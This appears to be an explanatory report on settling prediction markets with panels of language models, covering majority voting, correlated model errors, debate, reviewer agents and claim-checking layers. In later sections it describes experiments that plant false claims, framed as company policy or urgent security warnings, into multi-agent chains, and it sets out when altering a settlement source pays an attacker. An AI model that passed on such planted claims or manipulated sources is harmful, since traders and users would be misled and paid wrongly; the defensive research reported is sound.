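A common defence against one agent's bad judgment is to ask several models the same question and take the majority answer. The reasoning dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the voters err independently, a majority is more accurate than any one of them and approaches certainty as the group grows. Designers of AI panels often expect models from different companies to behave like Condorcet's voters, as Kohli (2026) notes in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

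Take three voters who are each right with probability p. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), because any of the three could be the one who errs. Together that makes

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

At p = 0.82 the result is about 0.914, so voting would cut the error rate from 18% to below 9%.

Voters are independent if learning that one got a question wrong gives no information about whether the others did. Judges who all read the packet with the revised payroll figure don't meet this condition.

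### Three models and 1,189 Kalshi questions

Kota tested voting on market settlement itself. The questions came from KalshiBench, a public collection of settled Kalshi markets, and covered 16 categories. For each question, the search engine Exa supplied a shared evidence packet. DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI GPT model read it under the same instructions, without seeing one another's answers. Each gave a Yes or No, a confidence between 0 and 1, and its reasoning. The models could not abstain, meaning answer that the evidence was insufficient to decide. Kota instructed them to use their best judgment if the evidence was ambiguous.

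Kota gave every model the same packet so that any difference between them would come from their reasoning and not from what they had found. This is sensible for comparing models, but it removes one of the main ways voters could differ.

A simple majority vote got 82.93% of the questions right, compared with 82.42% for DeepSeek, the best single model. In another version, each vote counted in proportion to the model's stated confidence, so that one confident model could outvote two hesitant ones, and this scored 83.43%. In whole questions, the majority vote got six more right than DeepSeek and the weighted vote twelve more. Condorcet's formula predicts a gain of more than 100. (When the models debated instead, they did worse than any of them alone.)

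The table leaves out five small categories with 31 questions in total. "Best single model" is whichever of the three did best in that category.

| Category | Questions | Best single model | Weighted vote | Models disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financials | 30 | 90.0% | 93.3% | 13.3% |
| Sports | 269 | 92.2% | 92.9% | 13.0% |
| Elections | 80 | 95.0% | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Entertainment | 230 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 11.7% |
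| World | 29 | 86.2% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Mentions | 52 | 76.9% | 80.8% | 19.2% |
| Politics | 311 | 76.2% | 79.4% | 24.4% |
| Climate and weather | 27 | 77.8% | 70.4% | 25.9% |
| Economics | 21 | 57.1% | 66.7% | 28.6% |
| Crypto | 59 | 67.8% | 66.1% | 18.6% |
| Companies | 50 | 62.0% | 58.0% | 20.0% |

Voting helped most in politics, where it got about ten more questions right than the best single model. In elections it got three fewer right, and Kota found cases where two models outvoted the one with the correct answer. The comparison slightly understates the benefit of voting, because nobody could pick the best model for each category in advance without a record of past results.

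The limits of voting are clearest on the company questions. The three models disagreed on only 10 of the 50, but the weighted vote got 21 wrong, so all three must have agreed on the wrong answer at least 11 times.

Voting also didn't make answers to related questions consistent. Kota counted 486 markets that supplied more than one question, such as whether each of several companies would go public. In 67 of them, the vote got some questions right and others wrong, although the evidence was the same. Kota warns that traders could exploit such discrepancies between related contracts.

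### How often the models failed together

The three models gave the same answer to 978 questions, and on 114 of those, or 9.6% of the whole set, they were all wrong. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about 0.6% of the set (0.176 × 0.177 × 0.188), or seven questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, although Llama's overall error rate was only 19%.

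Errors like these are correlated, meaning that several models make mistakes on the same cases more often than they would by chance. A correlation of 0 means that one model's errors don't help predict the other's, and 1 means that both fail on exactly the same questions. Kota found correlations of 0.529 between GPT and Llama, 0.580 between GPT and DeepSeek, and 0.689 between DeepSeek and Llama.

A formula from survey statistics converts such figures into an effective number of votes. With n voters and an average correlation ρ, it is

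n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The denominator is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance of the average vote. For Kota's models ρ is about 0.6, so three votes carry about as much information as 3 / 2.2, or 1.4, independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation would help very little, because the formula never rises above 1/ρ, or about 1.7 here.

The effective number is a useful warning, but it doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be, as Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) caution in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Suppose three models each get 20 out of 100 questions wrong, and every pair has ten errors in common. The pairwise correlation is 0.375, and the three votes count as about 1.7 independent votes. If all three models share the same ten errors, the majority is wrong on only those ten questions. But if each pair shares a different ten, two wrong models outvote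 the third on 30 questions, so the majority makes more errors than the 20 each model makes alone.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore recommends measuring the rate at which every model fails at once. A vote cannot give the right answer if none of the models did, so its accuracy cannot exceed one minus that rate. On this evidence, Kota's three models could reach at most 90.4% accuracy, however their answers were combined.

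When models disagree on a Yes/No question, at least one of them is right. The models in the vote disagreed on 211 questions, and the majority was right on only 122. The 89 errors on these questions were avoidable in principle, but avoiding them required knowing which model to believe. Chen tried to train programs to make that choice for general knowledge and mathematics questions. The most successful program recovered about 9% of the possible gain, though the true figure could easily be zero. A language model given the same job picked the same model every time.

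### Four ways to share a mistake

Kota read through wrong answers and described four causes that don't depend on debate, with an example of each. Kota gave no counts, so it is unclear which cause is most common.

The simplest reason is missing evidence. One contract paid out if the actor Glen Powell hosted an episode of season 51 of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but none of the ten sources in the packet mentioned him, even though several listed the season's confirmed hosts. All three models answered No, which was a sound inference from the lists they had. Because they all gave the same answer, no way of counting their votes could have corrected it.

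Misread timing led to a similar result for a contract on whether the S&P 500 index would rise above 6,699.99 between 19 March 2025 and 1 January 2026. The index did rise above that level, but the packet held only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The search had a latest permitted publication date but apparently no earliest one, so it could return old forecasts. The models recognized that a forecast can't show that the index passed the threshold, but they treated the lack of a later report as evidence that it hadn't.

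Models also invented readings of the rules. One contract asked whether "Star" would appear on Taylor Swift's album *The Life of a Showgirl*, and the rules made clear that this meant the word in the lyrics. One model decided the question was about a performer named Star and answered No with 0.75 confidence. The other two answered No because they didn't find the word in the lyric articles. Kota classes this as hallucination, since the articles covered the lyrics extensively. But the packets contained only extracts from pages, which the software limited to 2,000 characters by default. If the relevant line fell outside the extract, two of the three models lacked evidence rather than making something up.

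The last cause is shared caution. One contract depended on whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law before 2027 would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The sources indicated that the House bill would cut about $625 billion and that the Senate's version would add more than $200 billion. The recorded outcome was Yes. All three models concluded that the total would probably exceed $800 billion, but they answered No because no source confirmed that a bill had become law.

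Kota attributes that error to a cautious disposition that the three models share. The instructions may also have contributed, because they told every model to decide from "definitive evidence" and to prioritize outcomes that had already occurred. A model that followed them closely would have had little basis for answering Yes about a bill with no proof of enactment, and since it could not abstain, it had to answer No.

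In all four examples the correct answer was Yes and the models answered No. These are only a few cases, chosen for illustration, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. News outlets usually report that something happened and seldom that it didn't, so a packet that is missing the relevant report looks much like a packet about something that didn't happen. Voting is worst at removing errors that lean in one direction.

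### Weak points of the study

Kota calls the weighted vote's one-point gain over DeepSeek statistically significant but reports no test of that comparison. The thesis only tests the two kinds of vote against each other (p = 0.07) and against the debating system. As a rough check, the published counts imply that the simple majority vote was right on 25 questions that DeepSeek got wrong and wrong on 19 that DeepSeek got right. If neither method were better, a split at least that uneven would occur about 45% of the time. The counts don't determine the exact split for the weighted vote, but even the most favourable one they allow gives p ≈ 0.065 on the same kind of test, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

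The real uncertainty is larger, because the 1,189 questions come from 703 markets, and answers about the same market tend to be right or wrong together. With one question per market, voting scored 81.9% (95% confidence interval 78.9% to 84.6%). That range is much wider than a one-point gain. Voting may still help a little, but the study doesn't show that it does.

It is also unclear which GPT model took part, because Kota's account of the design names GPT-5 Nano while the results tables list GPT-4o. The GPT model's mistakes overlapped least with those of the other models, so a designer who wanted to copy the most independent member of the panel wouldn't know which GPT model to use.

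The answer key consists of Kalshi's own rulings, so a bad ruling can make correct answers count as shared errors. In the "Warner Brothers" case, for example, three models that accepted the phrase would have counted as three perfectly correlated errors. Some of the 114 joint failures may be of this kind, though it would take many bad rulings to account for most of them.

Newer models have since overtaken all three and would probably score higher, but the evidence is less encouraging on whether their mistakes would also be more independent of one another.

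### Whether stronger models err more alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, which has four answer choices per question, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's larger leaderboard, the rate was 42%, against about 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers.

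This measure doesn't apply directly to settling Yes/No questions. Such a question has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The risk then depends on how often the models are wrong on the same question, and multiple-choice agreement is only indirect evidence of that.

The same researchers simulated hiring, where shared errors can shut a person out entirely. Up to 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Many of these rejections could be justified, because every employer was filling the same job and some applicants were presumably unsuited to it. The 20% figure is therefore an upper limit on the harm from shared mistakes in that simulation.

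Hossain and colleagues tested newer models as judges that pick the better of two answers. The table gives their results on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of such judges.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
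| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Five open-weight and six frontier models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest models, from three different companies, had the most correlated errors. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. But they made far fewer mistakes, and their majority was the most accurate in the table. Higher correlation means that voting adds less to a strong model, but a panel of weaker models wouldn't necessarily do better.

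The cause of these shared errors is uncertain. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit by Kuai and colleagues, who point to shared training text, alignment methods and distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output. Hossain and colleagues tested one possible cause by giving three small models further training on human preferences. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, so that kind of training alone probably isn't responsible.

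Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of the trend. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) lists them among several possible reasons for correlated errors. Suppose three models each err independently on 6% of questions, and 3% of the recorded answers are wrong. Models that correctly answer a question with a wrong recorded answer are all marked wrong, which raises the measured correlation between their errors to about 0.29. The effect grows as models improve, because faulty recorded answers make up a larger share of the remaining errors. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they ran that check on the open-weight models, whose many real mistakes would hide the effect.

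Other results show that the similarity of models' errors depends heavily on the task. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini deviated least on a set of 62 tasks, and their deviations had a correlation of only 0.12. The weaker models' deviations had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another, which is the opposite of the usual pattern. But in Kohli's experiments, which used a different kind of task, versions of Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair, at 0.60.

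Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, also found a high correlation in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini gave probabilities for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This probably exaggerates how much the models share false beliefs, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No). Two models that answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any view about the questions. The models also leaned towards Yes on average, whereas Kota's examples all lean towards No, so a bias in forecasting may not carry over to settlement.

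### Which kinds of diversity help

Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Kohli gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel scored 72.0% and the best single model 71.8%. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same company (0.44) than between models from different companies (0.39). When Kohli kept one model per company, the effective number of independent votes fell to 1.9.

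The task may exaggerate the problem. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs that people disagree about and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the answers counted as errors are readings that many people share. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, nine votes were still worth only about 2.7 independent ones.

Changing how the models answered helped even less. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the options and adding randomness to the output all left the effective number at about 2.2. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. Kohli also tried other ways of combining the votes, such as giving more weight to more accurate models. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent votes. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors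 closely resembled those of two other members, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports a correlation of 0.591 between different small models on estimation questions. At that correlation, 30 models are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. None of the thousands of mixed teams it compared did significantly better than the best team of copies of one model.

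Models with very different abilities seem to fail on different questions. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the error correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight one averaged just 0.07. But adding five weaker models to the panel added many wrong votes, and the mixed panel scored below the three strongest models on RewardBench. On a second set of questions, the three strongest averaged 71% individually but only 68% as a majority, while the mixed panel scored 71.3%. Chen advises looking for models that fail on different questions instead of simply adding more. That advice fits both results as long as the models are good enough to be right when the others are wrong, which a designer can check only by scoring them on past markets of the same type.

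When models settle a market, varying the evidence probably helps more than varying the models. A fourth model would not have found Glen Powell in a packet that didn't mention him, but another search might have. A price database would have answered the S&P 500 question immediately. Kota recommends using such databases for questions about prices and web search for the rest.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a search misses the crucial fact 10% of the time, that every judge is wrong when it does, and that otherwise each judge is right 92% of the time, independently of the others. One judge is then right 82.8% of the time, close to the accuracy of Kota's models. A majority vote of three judges who share one packet is right 88.4% of the time, and adding more judges could never raise that above 90%. If the three judges each have a separate search and the searches fail independently, the vote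 is right 92.1% of the time.

Combining the three searches into one packet before the vote would do even better in this example, at about 98%, because the judges would lack the crucial fact only if all three searches missed it. With separate packets, if only one judge's search found a report of Powell hosting the show, the other two judges would outvote that judge. One good report should outweigh any number of pages that don't mention the event, but a vote counts each judge equally, regardless of what evidence they found.

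Pooling search results has a drawback when pages are misleading rather than just missing. If each of three searches has a 5% chance of returning a false report, the combined packet has a 14% chance of containing one, and every judge will read it. With separate packets, usually only one judge would read the false report, unless the searches draw on the same original. Three news sites that reprint one agency story count as one source, whichever search engine found them. Kota's design cannot show how these effects balance in practice, because every model read the same packet. The judging tasks that Kohli and Hossain and colleagues used cannot show this either, because they involved no searching.

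## What debate and reviewer agents catch and miss

Unlike a vote, which only counts the agents' answers, a check is meant to correct a wrong answer or at least stop it before anyone gets paid. In a debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's arguments and may revise their answers. A reviewer agent reads another agent's output and approves it or sends it back. A fixed program tests one condition, such as whether a date falls inside the contract's window, and always gives the same result for the same input.

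What a check can catch depends on what it receives.

| Check | What it receives | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | The evidence packet and the other agents' arguments | A date or source that one agent misread and another read correctly | Facts missing from the packet, and mistakes that all the agents share |
| Reviewer agent | Another agent's output, sometimes with its sources | Contradictions and faulty reasoning, plus copying errors if it has the sources | Without sources, any wrong figure that looks plausible |
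| Fixed program | Chosen fields, and sometimes a database | Wrong dates, wrong arithmetic, answers that contradict each other | Anything nobody wrote a rule for, and errors in the database |

In the invented payroll case, if the debaters all see the same packet containing only the revised figure, they have nothing to argue about. A fixed check, such as a required field for each figure's edition, would catch the error, but only if someone had thought to add it in advance.

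### A debate over 1,189 Kalshi questions

Kota ran the three models on the same questions again, this time as a debate. Each model first answered alone. It then received the original packet and the other two models' anonymized answers and reasoning, and gave a final answer. The majority of the final answers decided the question. This system got 76.11% right, compared with 82.93% for the simple vote and 81.24% for the weakest model working alone.

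In the thesis, the models gave 3,567 answers in each round, and only 88 of them changed, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, for a net loss of two correct answers. These counts don't support the thesis's explanation, "persuasive error propagation", in which a model with the correct answer gives it up after reading a confident but wrong argument.

Undoing these changes gives each model's accuracy before the debate. The thesis doesn't report the middle column below, which is calculated from Kota's figures.

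| Model | Run alone | Debate run, before debating | Debate run, after debating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 82.3% | 75.2% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek | 82.4% | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama | 81.2% | 76.2% | 76.4% |
| Average | 82.0% | 75.9% | 75.8% |

Almost the whole gap of six points was there before any model had read another's argument.

The debating system's extra mistakes came on questions where all three models agreed from the start. In the debate run, the system got 198 of 1,002 such questions wrong, compared with 114 of 978 in the voting run. On the remaining questions, where the models initially disagreed, the debating system made 86 mistakes and the vote made 89.

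Kota doesn't explain the gap. The thesis describes the first round as identical to the voting procedure, but the prompts in its appendix differ. The debate prompts included instructions to use only the evidence provided and to give detailed step-by-step reasoning, and they described the sources as reputable. Restricting the models to the packet might push them towards No whenever it lacks the crucial report. This is a guess, and the two runs may have differed in other ways, but all three models lost between five and seven points, which suggests a common cause. A cleaner test would compare a vote on the first-round answers with the final result of the same run.

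Kota also argues that debate does the most harm to the most independent model, because GPT changed 26 right answers to wrong ones and 16 wrong answers to right ones. With so few changes, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in six.

The study therefore suggests that this particular debate did very little, and is only weak evidence that debate is harmful. Kota had told the models to change an answer only if they found a specific error or evidence they had overlooked, and they changed 2.5% of their answers. The debate corrected 5.0% of the wrong answers (43 of 861) and made 1.7% of the right ones wrong (45 of 2,706). Because 76% of the first answers were right, the two effects nearly cancelled out. If 90% had been right, the same rates would have lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, though better models would probably have different rates.

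The models initially disagreed on 187 questions and agreed unanimously on 58 of them after the debate. Their answers to those 58 were right 57% of the time, compared with 80% on questions where they had agreed from the start. A system that treats agreement as a sign of reliability should therefore measure agreement before the agents debate.

### Other tests of debate

Much of the interest in debate among language models comes from work that Du and colleagues first published in 2023. According to Kota, they had three agents debate arithmetic problems over two rounds, and accuracy rose from roughly 70% to 95%. The agents did better when they shared their full reasoning than when they shared only their answers.

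When a debate ends in a majority vote, comparing it with a single model doesn't isolate the effect of the discussion, because voting can also improve accuracy. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) cites research in which the initial majority vote explained much of the gain credited to debate. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes a similar result from Choi and colleagues, who found no significant difference in accuracy between debating and answering independently once they combined the answers in the same way.

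*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) more fairly compares a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. The researchers formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, some using a single model and others a mix. Each group answered 100 questions per task, and the researchers repeated the test five times.

| Task | Groups that improved | Groups that got worse | Range of changes, in percentage points |
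|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 0 | 10 | −8.0 to −0.8 |
| General knowledge | 3 | 7 | −12.0 to +5.6 |
| Grade-school arithmetic | 6 | 4 | −6.8 to +4.4 |

Many of the smaller changes are within the margin of error, but the pattern across tasks is fairly clear. Arithmetic was the only task on which more groups gained than lost. Model strength also mattered. A group of three copies of GPT-4o mini, the strongest of the three models, changed by less than one point on every task, while a group of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40% to 28% on general knowledge.

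Agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. To discourage agreement for its own sake, Wynn and colleagues told the agents they would receive a payoff for correct answers. This didn't significantly reduce the changes from right to wrong, and in many cases there were more of them.

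These models are small, and current models may defend a correct answer better. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) tested agents on logic problems. Agents that started in a correct majority finished with the right answer more than 97% of the time, whichever model they ran on. Results varied much more between models when the majority was wrong, and the weaker models judged other agents' arguments poorly. Agents rarely corrected a wrong consensus, but those corrections contributed most to final accuracy.

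### When an agent can prove its point

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin distinguished between group tasks whose answer a member can demonstrate and tasks that depend on judgment. Kota uses this distinction to explain why debate might suit arithmetic better than settling prediction markets. One correct member can persuade the rest when the answer is demonstrable, but on questions of judgment the majority tends to win whether or not it is right.

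Debate can correct an arithmetic error because agents can check each step. If two agents claim that 17 × 24 is 418 and a third claims that it is 408, the third can write out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and the others can check the work regardless of how many agents made the mistake or how sure they sounded. Debate is less reliable when agents disagree about how to interpret a rule, such as whether "Warner Brothers" counts as saying "Warner Bros." One agent may argue that the rules require the exact name, and another that the two are the same name spoken aloud. Each can quote the rules accurately without proving the other wrong. An undecided agent can then judge only by how many agents take each side and how confident they sound, which is poor evidence when models tend to make the same mistakes.

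Designers have tried to reduce blind conformity in debates by filtering out answers in which agents have little confidence. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) objects that such confidence measures are unreliable and may make conformity worse. It also argues that nobody can grade an agent's reasoning during a debate without already knowing the answer, but that claim is too broad for settlement. If an agent has misread a date, another agent can quote the line that contains it. Debate seems most useful for disagreements like this, where an agent can point to evidence in the packet.

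Kota's results by category don't fit this explanation neatly. In sports, where results are easy to demonstrate, the debating system scored ten points below the confidence-weighted vote. On questions about companies, it scored ten points above the vote, a difference of five questions. Most of the overall gap arose before the debate, so these comparisons can't show which subjects suit debate.

It also matters whether an agent changes its mind simply because others disagree or because it finds a wrong argument convincing. To separate the two, *Not All Flips Are Conformity* compares GPT-4o's responses to a peer's bare answer, a bare assertion, text that does nothing to solve the problem, and plausible but wrong reasoning. Hiding how many agents hold each view might reduce conformity, but it wouldn't make a wrong argument less convincing.

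Debate is more useful when the agents hold different evidence. Kota's models all had the same packet, so none could tell the others a new fact. If they had searched separately, a model that found the report about Glen Powell could have quoted it to the two that would otherwise outvote it. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) examines this approach in forecasting and notes that earlier work had not studied how to distribute evidence across a panel. It is still unclear whether separate evidence would help in settlement, and a debater could pass on a false report as easily as a true one.

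### Reviewer agents and false alarms

A reviewer without sources can check only whether a text is consistent with itself and with the model's existing knowledge. The Reviewer in Singh and Pawar's chains of financial agents had no sources, and it made little difference. In the first chain, the researchers' two detection methods together found the same share of the planted errors before and after the Reviewer's check. In the second, the share of altered numbers still present fell only from 65.9% to 60.7%.

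GPT-4o did better when it audited the first chain's text from outside, also without sources, probably because it was told to look for suspicious claims. But Singh and Pawar don't report how many genuine figures it also flagged, and a reviewer could catch every error by flagging everything.

False alarms matter more when mistakes are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 settlements are wrong, and a reviewer flags half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. It raises 590 alarms, of which 490 are false. If each alarm only pauses the payout, 490 correct settlements are delayed unnecessarily. If the reviewer instead overturns each flagged answer, which on a Yes/No question means choosing the opposite one, it fixes 100 mistakes and creates 490 new ones.

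If a weaker system got 1,800 of the 10,000 wrong, the same reviewer would fix 900 mistakes and create 410 new ones. A reviewer with the power to overturn answers can therefore improve a poor system but make a good one worse. Before deciding how much authority to give the reviewer, a designer needs to know how often it corrects wrong answers and how often it overturns right ones, measured on the type of market in question.

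*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) tested language models on Polymarket questions that UMA settled. The models had limited success at predicting which markets people would dispute, but they were reliable and consistent at judging markets after a dispute had begun. Reviewing an answer before payout is closer to the first task, because nobody has yet pointed to a specific problem. The study scored judgments of disputed markets against UMA's final decision, so a model that repeated a mistake by UMA's voters would have counted as correct.

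### Checking every claim between agents

Xie and colleagues route every message between agents through a layer of software, whereas a reviewer usually reads a finished answer.

1. GPT-4o mini splits the message into single claims.
2. A small language model compares each claim with a record of claims that the layer has already confirmed. It labels a claim green if the record supports it, red if the record contradicts it, and yellow if neither is true.
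3. Depending on the setting, the layer checks none of the yellow claims ("Speed"), those from influential agents such as summarizers and decision-makers ("Balanced"), or all of them ("Strict"). The check combines a search of a knowledge base with GPT-4o mini's judgment.
4. If a message contains a red claim, the layer sends it back to its author with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a set number of failed attempts, it removes the claim and lets the rest through.

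The researchers tested the layer by planting false claims in three frameworks, sometimes presented as company policy or an urgent security warning. They compared it with self-reflection, in which each agent reviews its own message before sending it, and with two existing tools. AGrail checks whole messages, and the other tool checks whether each hand-over between agents follows permitted routes. In the table, a result counts as usable only if it is also free of the false claim.

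| Protection | Results free of the false claim | Usable results | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Message layer, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Message layer, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Message layer, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Route checker | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

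Most of the benefit came with the setting that used the fewest tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and providers usually charge for. Strict used almost twice as many tokens as Balanced and gained one or two points. Against false security warnings in the LangGraph framework, all three settings kept the claim out of 76.7% of results, so more checking did not help there.

AGrail and the route checker kept the false claim out of most results, but those results were rarely usable. Judging such tools only by the errors they stop would greatly overstate how well they work.

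A further test removed parts of the layer one at a time. When the layer could detect false claims but not block them, only 3.1% of results were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no protection. This version also used nearly five times as many tokens as the unprotected system.

The main results don't show how often the layer blocked a true claim. A high share of the chains' final results were usable, but a report can lose a true statement and still be usable. Every run contained a planted claim, so the tests don't measure how much the layer harms a chain in which nothing is wrong.

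Settlement would be harder for this design. Xie and colleagues built the knowledge base themselves, but a knowledge base would contain last month's payroll figure only if someone had just added it. The record of confirmed claims can also preserve a mistake. If the layer wrongly confirmed that payrolls rose by 87,000, it could later label the correct figure of 112,000 red and send it back for rewriting.

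### Going back to the source

Singh and Pawar also compared three arrangements of their second chain, using the same number-matching program, which allowed a difference of 2%.

| Arrangement | Altered numbers in the final report | Reports with no altered numbers |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 60.7% | 18.6% |
| One check at the end | 58.4% | 20.0% |
| A check after each of the first three agents | 16.2% | 68.6% |

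They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The comparison can't support so strong a claim, because the final check could not correct the report or hold it back. The text stayed the same, so the 2.3-point difference from the unchecked chain is just variation between runs. In a settlement system, however, a final check could stop the payout. The better argument for checking early is that raw figures are easier to match than figures an agent has already worked into prose.

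The checks after each agent intervened 266 times and rejected a correct number only once. Together they added about 0.9 seconds. But in 87 cases the next agent dropped the wrong number without replacing it with the right one. In a settlement chain, that would leave the judge with no figure, which is safe only if the judge can decline to answer.

The reports also scored lower for internal consistency, at 3.93 out of 5 versus 4.44 for the chain with a check at the end. The end check had changed nothing, yet the chain with no check scored 4.16, so part of the drop may be noise. The scorer had no access to the filings either, so it could give a high score to a coherent report built on a false figure.

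This program worked well because it had reference data. In settlement, the nearest equivalent is the source named in the rules, such as a government release or a league's official result. A source-level check means opening that document, finding the relevant passage, and comparing the number, unit, date and edition with what the extracting agent wrote. Rereading the packet cannot replace this check. In the Taylor Swift case, a program that searched the complete lyrics under the contract's word-matching rules could have answered the question directly.

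An agent can check prices and statistics even more simply, by looking them up directly. Kota gives the example of a question about whether bitcoin would be above $80,000 on 24 March 2025. A web search may return commentary, forecasts or prices from neighbouring days, while a price service such as CoinGecko can supply the figure for a given time. UMA's bot already works this way for sports and asset prices, where it scored best, although these are also among the easiest questions.

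A lookup still needs an exact request. For the bitcoin question, the request has to specify the exchange, the time and the time zone. For an index that must rise above a level within a period, it has to specify whether a brief high during the day counts or only the closing value. If the rules don't cover these details, the programmer's choice decides how the market settles. In the payroll case, the program would also have to request the original release instead of the current table.

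### Contracts that limit one another's answers

Exchanges often list several contracts on one event, and logic rules out some combinations of answers. For example, if payrolls rose by more than 110,000, they also rose by more than 100,000, and a bill that became law by June also became law by December. Only one candidate can win a single-seat election, so if the contracts cover every possible winner, exactly one must settle as Yes.

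A program can test all of this without knowing what happened. The election test is particularly useful for catching missing evidence, because an incomplete packet tends to produce a No. If every contract in a complete list comes back No, at least one answer is wrong. The test can't identify which one, but a failure is a reason to search again before paying out.

In Kota's 486 markets with more than one question, the debating system gave both right and wrong answers within the same market more often than the vote did (18.5% of markets compared with 13.8%). Kota suggests that debate makes the models more sensitive to how each question is framed.

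A simpler explanation is that the debating system made more mistakes. The published totals (1,189 questions from 703 markets) imply that each of the 486 markets with more than one question had exactly two. The vote got 85% of questions right, and the debating system got 79%. If the two answers in each market were independent, about 25% of these markets would have one right and one wrong answer under the vote, compared with about 33% under the debating system. The actual rates were 54% and 55% of these expected values, so the debating system's answers were about as consistent as one would expect given its lower accuracy.

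A consistency test might not have caught those mixed results. They are mixed only when compared with Kalshi's rulings, and many may contain no contradiction. Kota's example of such a market asks which companies will go public, and a Yes for Stripe is compatible with either answer for Klarna. The test could also miss markets where both answers were wrong, because two wrong answers can be consistent with each other. The vote got both questions wrong in 8.0% of the markets, and the debating system did so in 11.9%.

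Contradictions are also less likely when related contracts share evidence, as the six payroll contracts did. If the system had searched separately for each contract, some searches might have found 112,000 and others 87,000. The system might then have answered Yes at 110,000 and No at 100,000, which would have exposed the problem. Separate searches cost more money, but they can reveal errors that the consistency test would otherwise miss.

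## Attacks on the data that settlement relies on

Comparing the evidence packet with the original source shows whether an agent copied the source correctly, but not whether the source is right. If a weather station reports 22°C on an 18°C day, the search agent finds 22°C and the extracting agent copies it. The judges all agree, and a reviewer who checks the station's records finds the same number. The money goes to the wrong side even though no agent made a mistake.

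The market price is less useful as a safeguard here than in the payroll case, where traders had heard the true figure announced. When a contract names one weather station, traders bet on what that station will record. Once it records a false 22°C, the contract for 22°C rises towards $1, so the price supports the false reading.

A source can also fail without an attacker, as the federal website did in the shutdown case. According to a16z crypto, it remains unclear why the site was updated late, and nothing suggests that a trader caused the delay. Waiting longer or checking the page again would not have helped, because the rules made the later date the correct answer. The contract needed different rules, such as settling on the date the bill became law and using the website only as evidence of that date. An insider could also easily exploit a contract like this. For example, a web editor who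 had bet on the 13th could have won by posting the update a day late.

### When an attack pays

Suppose a trader holds contracts that will lose unless the source changes. The trader could try to mislead the agents with planted text or buy votes in a dispute, but may find it easier to change the source itself. On average, doing so pays if

pG > C + qF

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, G is what the contracts pay if it does, and C is the cost of changing the source. The chance of getting caught is q and the penalty is F, so the expected penalty is qF. If the contracts might have paid out without the attack, p should be only the amount by which the attack raises their chance of paying out.

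If a trader buys contracts to carry out the attack, C includes the price of those contracts. A trader who already holds losing contracts has spent that money either way, so the attack only has to cover the other costs.

The table applies the condition to three invented markets.

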